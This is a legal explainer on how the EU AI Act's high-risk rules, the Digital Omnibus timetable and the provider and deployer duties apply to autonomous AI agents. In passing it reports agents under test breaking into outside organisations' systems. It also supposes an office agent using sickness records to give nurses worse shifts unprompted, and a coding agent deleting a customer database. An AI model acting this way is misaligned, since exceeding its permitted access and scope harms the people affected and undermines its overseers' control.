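# How the EU AI Act's high-risk rules and testing exemptions apply to autonomous AI agents

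## What does the AI Act regulate, and which parts apply now?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. As a regulation, it directly binds companies and public bodies in every member state. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August that year. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council amended it through a second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

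The Act's rules take effect in stages between February 2025 and August 2028. The largest block, the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, does not apply yet.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually with software tools such as a web browser or an e-mail account. The Act has no separate legal category for agents, so the duties of anyone who builds, sells or uses one come from its general rules for AI systems and AI models.

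### A law on the pattern of product safety

The EU regulates the safety of toys, lifts, medical devices and many other goods through a common template that lawyers call the New Legislative Framework. The legislator sets essential requirements. Before the first sale, the manufacturer shows that the product meets them, with an independent body taking part for some goods, and then puts the CE mark on it. National market surveillance authorities check goods on sale and can order a company to withdraw or recall them. The AI Act's preamble ties the rules on high-risk AI to this framework, in a passage that the non-profit Future of Life Institute publishes online as *Recital 9*.

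Duties under a law like the AI Act can apply only if there is a product whose purpose can be described in advance and a provider who acts as its manufacturer. Most of the checks take place before the product is released.

Some of the law's wording fits software poorly. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Digital Omnibus, concerns AI systems already on sale. Its test is whether a first "individual unit" of the same "type and model" reached the market before a certain date. This is easy to apply to a lift, but it is less clear what counts as a unit when an agent runs on its provider's servers and thousands of customers use the same copy over the internet.

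The Act also goes further than ordinary product law by protecting fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and by placing duties on organisations that use AI systems as well as on those that sell them. It also accounts for systems that change after release. Its definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and the Act provides for monitoring after release and for a new assessment after certain changes.

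### The basic terms

The table applies the main definitions of Article 3 to a hypothetical AI agent that reads job applications, writes to the candidates and draws up a shortlist. Most of these definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's unofficial consolidated text of the amended Act.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
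| AI system | A machine-based system, with some degree of autonomy, that infers from its input how to produce outputs | The recruitment agent as a whole, with its instructions and its access to e-mail |
| General-purpose AI model | A model able to do a wide range of tasks and to be built into many systems | The large language model on which the agent runs |
| Provider | Whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name | The software company that sells the agent under its brand |
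| Deployer | Whoever uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity | A hospital that hires nurses with the agent's help |
| Placing on the market | First making a system or model available on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity | The software company opens subscriptions to customers in the EU |
| Putting into service | Supplying a system for first use to a deployer, or for the provider's own use, in the EU and for its intended purpose | The software company starts to fill its own vacancies in Dublin with the agent |
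| Intended purpose | The use the provider means a system to have, as shown by its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation | Shortlisting job applicants, as the company's manual and website describe it |

Agents are almost certainly AI systems under the Act. The definition covers systems with "varying levels of autonomy", with no upper limit, and its examples of outputs include decisions that can influence "physical or virtual environments". An agent influences a virtual environment when it sends an e-mail or changes a file.

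The AI Act gives providers of models and providers of systems separate duties. A model is the trained component, and it becomes part of a system when somebody adds what people need to use it, such as an interface, instructions and tools. One company may provide both, but often a developer supplies the model and another firm builds the agent, which makes that firm the provider of the system.

A provider can place a product on the market through any distribution channel. Orrick's *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on the Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a law firm's summary of Commission guidance, lists access through an API (an interface that lets one program call another), cloud services, downloads, physical copies and software inside a physical product. The provider doesn't have to charge for the product, so a free chatbot from a commercial company counts.

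Article 3 defines "putting into service" only for AI systems. A company that starts using its own AI system in the EU for its intended purpose has put it into service, even if it never sells a copy. Placing on the market is the only form of release in the definitions that covers a general-purpose model, which matters for models that a developer keeps in-house.

The provider decides the intended purpose, within limits. Advertising and public statements count along with the manual, so a company cannot describe a narrow use in its documentation and sell the product for a broader one. Article 3 also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, "including other AI systems".

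The Act mentions agents by name once, in Annex XIV, which the Digital Omnibus added. The annex lists codes that specify which kinds of AI system an independent assessment body is competent to assess. One code is for systems that use emerging technologies "not covered by other codes, including Agentic AI". This code creates no duties for anyone who makes or uses an agent. It is also hard to apply, because another code already covers systems based on general-purpose models, and most of today's agents are based on such models.

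### Risk tiers for systems, a separate track for models

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk of their use. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, distinguishes four levels.

In the Act's top risk tier, Article 5 now bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The Digital Omnibus added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

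High-risk systems are lawful, but they will have to meet detailed requirements and pass a conformity assessment before release. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk in two ways. The first applies to AI that is a product under the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, if that product needs a third-party assessment. Software in a surgical robot is an example. The second applies to systems whose intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The invented recruitment agent is high-risk in the second way, since Annex III includes filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. It is harder to determine whether an agent is high-risk when it has no such definite use, as is the case for many agents.

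The next tier down consists of the transparency duties in Article 50. For example, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, and providers must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as such. These duties can apply in addition to the high-risk rules. The recruitment agent writes to candidates, so it may fall under both.

All other AI systems are classed as minimal or no risk, and the European Commission says most systems fall into this category. The Act sets no product requirements for them, but providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among their staff. Under the 2026 amendment, they no longer have to ensure a "sufficient" level of AI literacy.

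General-purpose AI models are outside this pyramid. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on them during the negotiations. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by Tristan Marcelin of the Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, explains that the Act regulates systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The duties for these models do not depend on the intended purpose of any particular product. Every provider has some duties, mainly on documentation and copyright. Providers of the most capable class, models with systemic risk, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks under Article 55.

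An agent that runs on a large language model therefore comes under two sets of rules. The chapter on models governs the model, and the risk tiers govern the agent. A provider can comply fully with one set while breaching the other.

The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, it also has sole authority to supervise AI systems when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its general-purpose model. That would cover an OpenAI or Google agent that runs on its developer's own model. National authorities still supervise those systems in critical infrastructure, law enforcement, border control, financial institutions, the courts and Annex I products. They also supervise most agents that a firm builds on somebody else's model, and most organisations that only use an agent.

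### Who falls under the Act

Under Article 2(1), the Act covers providers that place an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, or put a system into service in the EU, even if they are based outside the EU. It also covers deployers established or located in the EU, importers and distributors of AI systems, and manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their own product.

Article 2(1)(c) also applies the Act to providers and deployers outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used in the EU. Suppose a recruitment agency in Ohio runs the invented agent on American servers and sends the shortlist to a client in Madrid. The Act applies to the agency and to the agent's provider because the client uses the output in Spain, even though nobody has sold the agent in Europe.

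This clause covers only AI systems. Article 2(1) applies to foreign developers of general-purpose models when they place a model on the EU market, and it has no parallel rule about the model's output. Article 3 leaves open what it means to use an output in the EU. This hardly matters for a shortlist in Madrid, but it could matter a good deal for an agent whose outputs are actions on other people's computers.

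The Act does not apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and private individuals have no duties as deployers when they use AI for themselves. AI systems under free and open-source licences are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. The Act also exempts scientific research and testing before release, but the testing exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

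### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone them until it had confirmed that standards and other support were available, but no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Parliament and the Council removed that condition and made those two deadlines the fixed start dates.

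Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on the Digital Omnibus on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, a report in Agence Europe's daily news bulletin. The Council approved it on 29 June. In a press release republished by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) as *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Council said the legislators had treated the new dates as the most urgent part of the package. The Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

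Article 113 of the amended Act and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* give these dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, scope, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties by the Commission; transparency duties (Article 50) |
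| 2 December 2026 | The ninth prohibition; the marking of synthetic content by systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for products under Annex I |

Only some of the rules on high-risk systems are postponed. Article 113 delays Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III (Articles 6 to 27), which cover classification, the requirements for the system itself, and the duties of providers, deployers and others in the supply chain. It does not delay Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on classification. Other provisions on high-risk systems have no postponed date of their own and have formally applied since 2 August 2026. These include the conformity assessment procedure in Article 43, incident reporting in Article 73 and the right to an explanation of certain decisions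 in Article 86.

*Omnibus VII* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of Commission slides for national officials that the Council circulated, states that no AI system counts as high-risk until Article 6 applies, so high-risk duties elsewhere in the Act may formally be in force but bind nobody. The slides are a working document about the proposal and have no legal force, but their reasoning seems sound and also applies to the final text, which delays the same three sections. No agent is therefore legally a high-risk AI system until December 2027, whatever work it does.

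Under Article 111, the high-risk rules will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. General-purpose models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the legislators gave two reasons for the delay: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to supervise the rules. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, which is much simpler than working out what a phrase such as "appropriate level of accuracy" demands. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament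 briefing, the two bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others are still in development.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, as the Commission noted in slides that the Council of the EU circulated, so providers could have complied by other means while the standards were late. Legislators mainly argued that without standards, guidance and working authorities, compliance would have cost companies considerably more than keeping the original date was worth. If the remaining standards are delayed again, legislators could make the same argument in 2027, but the dates are now fixed and only another amendment could move them.

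For an agent on the EU market in December 2026, the rules in force are the prohibitions, the transparency duties, the AI literacy duty and, for the underlying model, the chapter on general-purpose models. The high-risk rules, which contain the most requirements for how a system must work, do not apply yet, and companies have a year to prepare for them. These rules start from a purpose that the provider writes down before release, but an agent chooses many of its own steps after release, in situations the provider may not have foreseen. One question is therefore whether such rules fit agents once they are on the market. Another is whether a law that takes release as its starting point covers agents at all while they are still being tested. In 2026, agents under test got into the computer systems of outside organisations.

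## When is an AI agent a high-risk system?

An AI agent is a high-risk system if its provider intends it for one of the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, or if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or a safety component of one. How independently the agent works hardly affects its classification. A program that marks school exams in a single step is high-risk, while an agent that spends two days writing software on its own usually isn't. No provider has to classify its agent before December 2027, but many agents companies are designing now will still be on sale then.

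### Agents as AI systems

An agent can be high-risk only if it meets the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a compliance guide for companies that build agents, concludes that agents meet every element of that definition.

An agent is machine-based because it is software, and any degree of autonomy meets the definition's autonomy requirement. Under the definition, a system "may" adapt after deployment, so adaptiveness is optional, though many agents do adapt by storing notes from earlier tasks and changing their plans when a step fails. Agents also work towards objectives, which can be explicit, like an instruction to find five nurses for the night shift, or implicit in how a developer trained the model.

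The system must also infer from its input how to produce its outputs. An agent does this each time its language model reads the result of one step and chooses the next. Older office software that copies invoices from one program to another by fixed rules does not infer, so it is not an AI system even if its seller calls it an agent. The last element is influence on a physical or virtual environment, which Nannini and colleagues say separates agents from models that only produce text.

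The European Commission takes the same view in the questions and answers of its AI Act Service Desk, a help service for companies. It writes that the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover agents, which are not a separate category of AI. An agent typically contains at least one general-purpose AI model, and it counts as a system because it usually has some form of interface. The Commission says it can't be more precise because people use the word "agent" for different kinds of software. It also calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

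### Why autonomy does not decide the tier

The most detailed account of how to classify a system is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. For the uses in Annex III, the Commission writes, classification depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of them. Human involvement has no effect because it doesn't change what the system is for. An agent therefore stays in the same tier whether or not a person approves its decisions.

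Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. If oversight removed high-risk status, a provider could avoid all the other requirements by meeting that one.

Autonomy does count in two other places in the Act. The European Commission notes that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates it as a model with systemic risk. Under Article 7, the Commission must also consider how autonomously a system acts when deciding whether to add a use to Annex III. Any new use must fall within the annex's eight existing areas, so only Parliament and the Council, not the Commission, could add autonomous agents as such.

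The guidelines are still a draft, although Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue them by February 2026. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (a software vendor's guide) and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high-risk guidelines* (a newsletter) report that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have done so by early December. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the latest developments up to 24 November, including a consultation on another part of the high-risk rules, but no final guidelines.

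Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They should still carry weight in practice. Observers expect national authorities to follow the Commission's reading, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard.

### Agents in regulated products

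The product route in Article 6(1) covers Annex I products and their safety components if the product needs a third-party assessment. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a clinical agent that suggests diagnoses from patient data. If its intended purpose makes it a medical device, both the medical devices regulation and the AI Act apply. An agent that only books appointments in the same clinic would not normally be a medical device.

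The 2026 amendment narrowed the term "safety component". The original definition covered any component that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. The European Parliament summarises the new definition as covering only AI systems that are likely to have a negative impact. ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* that legislators excluded systems used solely for user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance.

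Those exclusions cover much of what agents inside products do. An agent that schedules a lift's maintenance visits or reduces its electricity use would probably fall outside the new definition. An agent that decides whether the lift may move after a fault would remain a safety component, even if it also did the excluded tasks, because the exclusions apply only to systems used "solely" for those tasks. The narrower definition does not affect an agent that is itself the regulated product, such as diagnostic software.

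The legislators also changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's requirements apply directly only to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under Section B, which includes cars and aircraft, the EU has to write the requirements into the law for each sector. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendment, reports that the machinery regulation has moved from Section A to Section B because it might have overlapped with the AI Act. The rules for an agent that controls a warehouse robot will therefore come mainly from machinery law.

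The narrower definition of "safety component" and the product route both take effect on 2 August 2028, according to the Digital Policy Alert database entry *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*.

### The eight areas of Annex III

Most agents are software services rather than parts of a physical product, so Annex III matters more to their providers. It covers eight areas and gives a closed list of uses for each. The table summarizes these lists and adds a hypothetical task for each area.

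| Area | Main uses on the list | A task that could make an agent high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Remote identification, categorisation by sensitive traits, emotion recognition | Searching camera footage for a person's face |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity | Closing valves when the pressure in a gas network rises |
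| Education | Admission, marking, choosing a level of education, detecting cheating | Marking final exams |
| Employment | Recruitment, promotion and dismissal, allocating tasks by behaviour or personal traits, monitoring performance | Ranking job applicants |
| Essential services | Public benefits, credit scores, life and health insurance, emergency calls | Deciding which caller gets an ambulance first |
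| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, the risk of offending or the risk of becoming a victim; lie detectors; profiling | Rating the reliability of a witness statement |
| Migration and borders | Examining asylum and visa applications, assessing risks, identifying people, lie detectors | Assessing an asylum claim |
| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to interpret facts and law, influencing votes | Proposing a ruling to a judge |

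An agent can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. The European Commission gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering. The firm acts on its own behalf, not for the police, so the system doesn't fall under law enforcement. Similarly, an agent that books meeting rooms for a personnel department isn't covered by the list of high-risk employment uses.

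Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents into nine types by what they do. Most of the nine share a similar design, in which a language model calls external tools, but their legal positions differ widely. A recruitment agent is high-risk because of its ordinary work. Agents for customer service, accounting and IT operations become high-risk only in certain roles, for example if an accounting agent also assesses people's creditworthiness. For coding agents, marketing agents and personal assistants, they list no high-risk trigger. Their description of healthcare agents as high-risk "by definition" is too broad, since their own analysis depends on whether the agent meets the definition of a medical device. Their entry for IT operations also needs a qualification, because Annex III covers only safety components in critical infrastructure. An agent that writes weekly reports on a power grid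 would not be covered.

### The exception for minor tasks

An agent with a use in Annex III can still avoid high-risk status. Article 6(3) contains an exception, which the Commission calls a filter, for a system that its provider intends to do one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
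- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

The filter is meant for systems that do not materially influence a decision. It does not apply to agents that are high-risk through the product route. The provider decides whether its system qualifies. The European Commission says that meeting one condition is enough, without a separate test of risk, but that providers must read the conditions narrowly. Providers that use the filter must document their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database. If a provider misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, the authorities can order it to comply and fine it.

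Agents that act on their own conclusions seldom fit these exemptions. The Commission accepts that scanning visa files, filing them in fixed folders and marking exact duplicates are procedural tasks. The system loses the exemption if it evaluates and ranks documents, labels them as more or less useful, or suggests next steps. It can count as preparatory if it gives an official general information, such as the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome in the case at hand. An agent that rejects an application goes further than that, so it does not count as preparatory either. The exemptions for improving or checking an assessment that a person has completed do not cover an agent that carries out the assessment itself from the beginning.

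Some agents do qualify for the exemption, though. The Commission would exempt a system that flags incomplete forms for return to the applicant. An agent could do this in several steps, checking the form, writing to the applicant and filing the corrected version, without judging the merits of the application. Acting without supervision doesn't disqualify an agent, but evaluating a person or a case can.

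Article 6(3) also bars any Annex III system that profiles people from using the filter. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Predicting how well someone will do a job is profiling, but sorting people by age or height may not be. The people profiled need not be the ones the decision is about. In one of the Commission's examples, a system that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions might otherwise satisfy the filter, but it is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Agents that assess applicants, employees or borrowers will almost always profile them.

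### Several agents with a joint purpose

Developers often divide a task among several agents. One might extract facts from CVs, another compare them with the job description, and a third write the replies. The European Commission treats such a combination as a single AI system if its joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, because providers might otherwise classify each agent separately and present it as a minor tool. This explicitly includes agentic systems that interact "through linked actions", as long as the actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and don't feed into the decision can keep their exemption.

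The draft is inconsistent on this point. In a later paragraph on the filter, the Commission denies the exemption to a system that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the whole must serve a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would deny the exemption to a duplicate-checker merely because it belongs to a group of agents. The earlier passage makes more sense because it makes the exemption depend on influence on a decision, as Article 6(3) does. The Commission could easily correct the later paragraph in the final version.

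*Boiling the Frog (2026)*, a paper presenting a safety benchmark for agents, reads the rule even more broadly, as potentially making all general-purpose AI models high-risk. This reading is too broad because Article 6 classifies systems, not models, and the Commission's rule on linked actions covers only combinations with a high-risk purpose.

The general part of the draft doesn't say who the provider is when the agents come from different companies. If a hospital buys three agents, combines them into a system for selecting nurses and starts using it, the definition of a provider suggests that the hospital is the provider, because it has developed a new system and put it into service for its own use. This would apply even if the hospital has never written any software.

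### The hiring agent

Suppose the software company from the earlier example (the provider) gives its recruitment agent more tasks. A hospital (the deployer) asks the agent to fill ten nursing posts. The agent searches career sites and invites suitable nurses to apply. It then reads the applications, scores each candidate, sends rejections to the lowest scorers and passes a ranked shortlist to the personnel department.

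Like the simpler version, the hiring agent is clearly high-risk under point 4(a) of Annex III. The company can't use the filter to avoid this classification, because scoring nurses on their suitability is profiling. Even if the filter allowed profiling, the agent would be doing more than a narrow procedural task under the Commission's draft, because it gives scores.

If the company required a personnel officer to approve every rejection, the agent would still be high-risk because its purpose would be the same. Splitting it into a search agent, a scoring agent and an e-mail agent would not change that either, because together they would still select nurses. A separately sold tool that only checks whether applicants have attached their nursing licence might well be exempt.

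### General-purpose agents

The hiring agent has one obvious purpose, but many agents are sold for general office work. Their providers may never mention recruitment, even though the agents can read CVs as easily as invoices. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a law article on how the Act deals with agents, says it was unsettled whether a provider could avoid high-risk status just by describing a different use, or whether authorities could consider how customers actually use the agent.

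Under paragraph 12 of its draft, the European Commission looks at everything the provider publishes or agrees about the system: the instructions, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, advertising and technical documentation. If these present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly if the system's capabilities make them feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A provider therefore can't keep a general-purpose agent out of the high-risk tier just by not mentioning a high-risk use such as hiring.

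A ban in the terms of service does not keep an agent out of the high-risk category if the provider's examples or marketing promote the banned use. For example, an office agent's terms might forbid customers to use it for recruitment, while a video on the provider's website shows a manager dropping forty CVs into a folder and asking the agent for the best five. Under paragraph 12, the agent is high-risk because the video promotes the banned use. To change that, the provider would have to remove the video and state the ban on recruitment clearly and consistently in all its material.

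Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the paragraph as "much-needed clarity". They read it to mean that a disclaimer also fails if the provider's materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The Commission's wording is more favourable to providers. The Commission disregards a disclaimer only if the provider's presentation allows for or promotes the use, and it mentions feasible and foreseeable uses when discussing materials that set no consistent limits. A company that consistently excludes use in hiring could thus keep a very capable agent out of the high-risk tier, even if it suspects some customers will ignore the limit.

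This fits Article 3, which defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose. It differs from the advice of Nannini and colleagues, who wrote before the draft came out. They tell providers of general-purpose agent platforms either to restrict the purpose by both contract and technical means or to design for the strictest tier they can foresee. In paragraph 12, the Commission doesn't require technical restrictions, but an agent's refusal to rank CVs would be much better evidence of a genuine limit than a sentence in the terms.

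Article 3 defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies, so a provider might object that the Commission is treating a use as intended when the provider said nothing about it. But a company that advertises an agent for any office task has specified a broad purpose that naturally includes sorting job applications. The objection is stronger for an agent with a narrower description, such as one for scheduling and correspondence, that a customer might also use for recruitment.

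### When a customer becomes the provider

A customer can also turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one. Under Article 25(1), a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes on the duties of a provider if it does one of these things:

- it puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although the companies can divide the duties differently by contract
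- it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A hospital group that offered the hiring agent to its clinics under its own brand would be in the first situation. The third situation matters most for flexible agents.

Suppose a software firm sells developers a coding agent whose documentation covers only writing, testing and repairing programs. A bank gives the agent access to customers' account statements and tells it to calculate a credit score for every loan applicant. Point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons, so the bank has made the agent high-risk by changing its purpose. The bank replaces the software firm as the system's provider and has to meet the high-risk requirements, including the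 conformity assessment.

Whether the agent is high-risk depends on how the bank uses it. If the bank only lends to companies and the agent examines their balance sheets, the agent is not high-risk. The European Commission says this holds even if the agent also checks the creditworthiness of an owner who backs the loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. If the bank's programmers use the agent to write a separate scoring program, the agent is still being used for coding, but the new program may itself be a high-risk AI system. The bank would be its provider in that case too.

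A bank may know very little about how the agent works, so Article 25(2), as amended in 2026, requires the software firm to cooperate with the bank. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the firm must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing. These duties do not apply if the firm "clearly specified" that customers should not adapt its system into a high-risk one.

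Together with paragraph 12, this exception means the duty to cooperate applies in rather few cases. A general-purpose agent sold without limits on its use is high-risk from the start, so no change of purpose is needed to make it so. A provider that clearly excludes high-risk uses avoids high-risk status and usually the duty to cooperate as well. The duty mainly affects firms like the one with the coding agent, which described a narrow purpose but never ruled out others. Such firms have an obvious incentive to add an exclusion, which would leave their customers without their help.

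It is also unclear how much a customer must do to change a system's purpose. *Boiling the Frog* discusses an employee who uses a general-purpose agent to filter job applications. It argues that someone must be the provider of a high-risk system in this case, and concludes that the agent's provider fills that role. Under the Commission's draft, that is correct if the agent's provider did not exclude such uses. If it did, the employer is more likely to be the provider of the high-risk system. A standing instruction to filter all applications would seem to change the purpose, but it is doubtful that one employee's afternoon experiment would. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may settle the question.

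### Can a fixed purpose describe an agent that plans for itself?

Some critics think the whole approach is wrong for agents. *Mind The Gap (2026)*, a paper on agents in several legal systems, calls the reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". An agent repeatedly reasons, acts and observes the result, and it may take steps toward its goal that nobody programmed. The paper therefore argues that a description written before release can't capture what the agent will do. Gardhouse and colleagues argue more cautiously that because agents are adaptable and often built for general use, their context of use is hard to determine in advance, and systems with serious effects may escape the Act's main requirements. Their analysis builds on a 2025 report on agents by The Future Society, a think tank.

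Nannini and colleagues reply that the Act regulates what people use AI for and leaves the technical design open on purpose. To classify an agent, they say, a provider should list its external actions, the field it operates in and the people whose rights it affects, regardless of how it plans its work. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk and one that summarises meetings is not, although both may use the same technology.

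This answers much of the criticism in *Mind The Gap*. A system's intended purpose is what it is used for, and an agent can serve the same purpose in many ways. The hiring agent may search different career sites from day to day or rewrite its scoring method halfway through, but it is still selecting nurses, so its provider can classify it without predicting those steps.

The reply is weaker if the agent's own plan leads it into a different use. Suppose a ward manager asks a general office agent to fill the gaps in next month's rota. The agent finds the sickness records and, without being told to, gives the least popular shifts to nurses who were often ill. Allocating tasks by individual behaviour or personal traits is a high-risk use under point 4(b). If the provider sold the agent for all kinds of office work, paragraph 12 covers the case, because the agent was already high-risk before the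 manager used it. But if the provider had consistently excluded personnel decisions, the use is outside the intended purpose. Article 25(1) doesn't clearly apply either, since it requires somebody to have changed that purpose, and the manager only asked for a rota. The agent could then do high-risk work without being a high-risk system, and neither the provider nor the hospital would have the duties of a high-risk system's provider.

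The general principles in the Commission's draft do not resolve this case. At present, a provider that excludes a use has to describe the limit but does not have to check that the agent keeps to it. The Commission could narrow this gap in the final version by requiring the provider to take reasonable technical steps to prevent the excluded use.

The critics are also right that agents can do great harm in uses that Annex III doesn't list, such as when a coding agent deletes a company's customer database. Nannini and colleagues point out that other EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability may apply to agents. Those laws can provide remedies or impose their own duties, but they don't make the coding agent high-risk, so its provider doesn't have to put it through the AI Act's checks before release.

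## What must be checked before a high-risk agent is released?

Before releasing a high-risk agent in the EU, its provider must show that it meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act. For most Annex III uses, including recruitment, the provider does this itself, without an outside body examining the agent first. These duties start in December 2027 for Annex III uses and in August 2028 for regulated products.

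### From design to registration

The conformity assessment is one step in a longer process. The software company that sells the hiring agent, which finds nurses, scores them and sends rejections, would have to:

1. design the agent to meet the requirements on risk management, data, documentation, logs, instructions, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
2. write technical documentation that demonstrates this
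3. set up a quality management system
4. carry out the conformity assessment
5. sign an EU declaration of conformity, by which it takes responsibility for the agent's compliance
6. add the CE mark, in digital form because the agent is software
7. register itself and the agent in an EU database.

The quality management system in step 3 concerns the company more than the agent. Under Article 17, it consists of written policies and procedures for designing and testing the agent, handling data, managing changes and reporting serious incidents. It also states which managers and staff are responsible for each task. For example, if the developer of the agent's language model releases a new version, the company's procedures should specify who decides whether to adopt it and which tests must be repeated before adoption. A small company can use a simpler system if it provides the same level of protection.

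### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 provides two procedures for the uses in Annex III. Under Annex VI, "internal control", the provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and verifies that it designed the agent and planned its monitoring as the documentation describes. Annex VII instead requires checks by a notified body, an independent assessment organisation approved by a national authority. The notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation, can demand further tests or run its own, and issues a certificate if it is satisfied.

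| Agent | Procedure |
|---|---|
| Biometric agent whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | The provider chooses between Annex VI and Annex VII |
| Biometric agent whose provider has not, or for which neither exists | Annex VII, with a notified body |
| Agent for a use in the other seven areas of Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | Annex VI, without a notified body |
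| Agent in a product under Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device | The procedure in the law for that product, which must also cover the AI Act's requirements |

The company can therefore do its own assessment of the hiring agent, however independently the agent works. The legislators explained in the Act's preamble that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because professional certifiers had experience with product safety but less with the different risks of AI. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas later.

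Self-assessment relies heavily on the documentation. The company must keep it for ten years and hand it over if an authority makes a reasoned request. The authority can ask for it without a complaint or an incident, but the Act doesn't require the authority to check it before release.

### Risk management

Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the agent's life. Before release, the provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks the agent poses to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use it as intended. The provider then evaluates and addresses these risks and those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It should first try to remove each risk through design, then add controls for the risks that remain, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing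 the agent.

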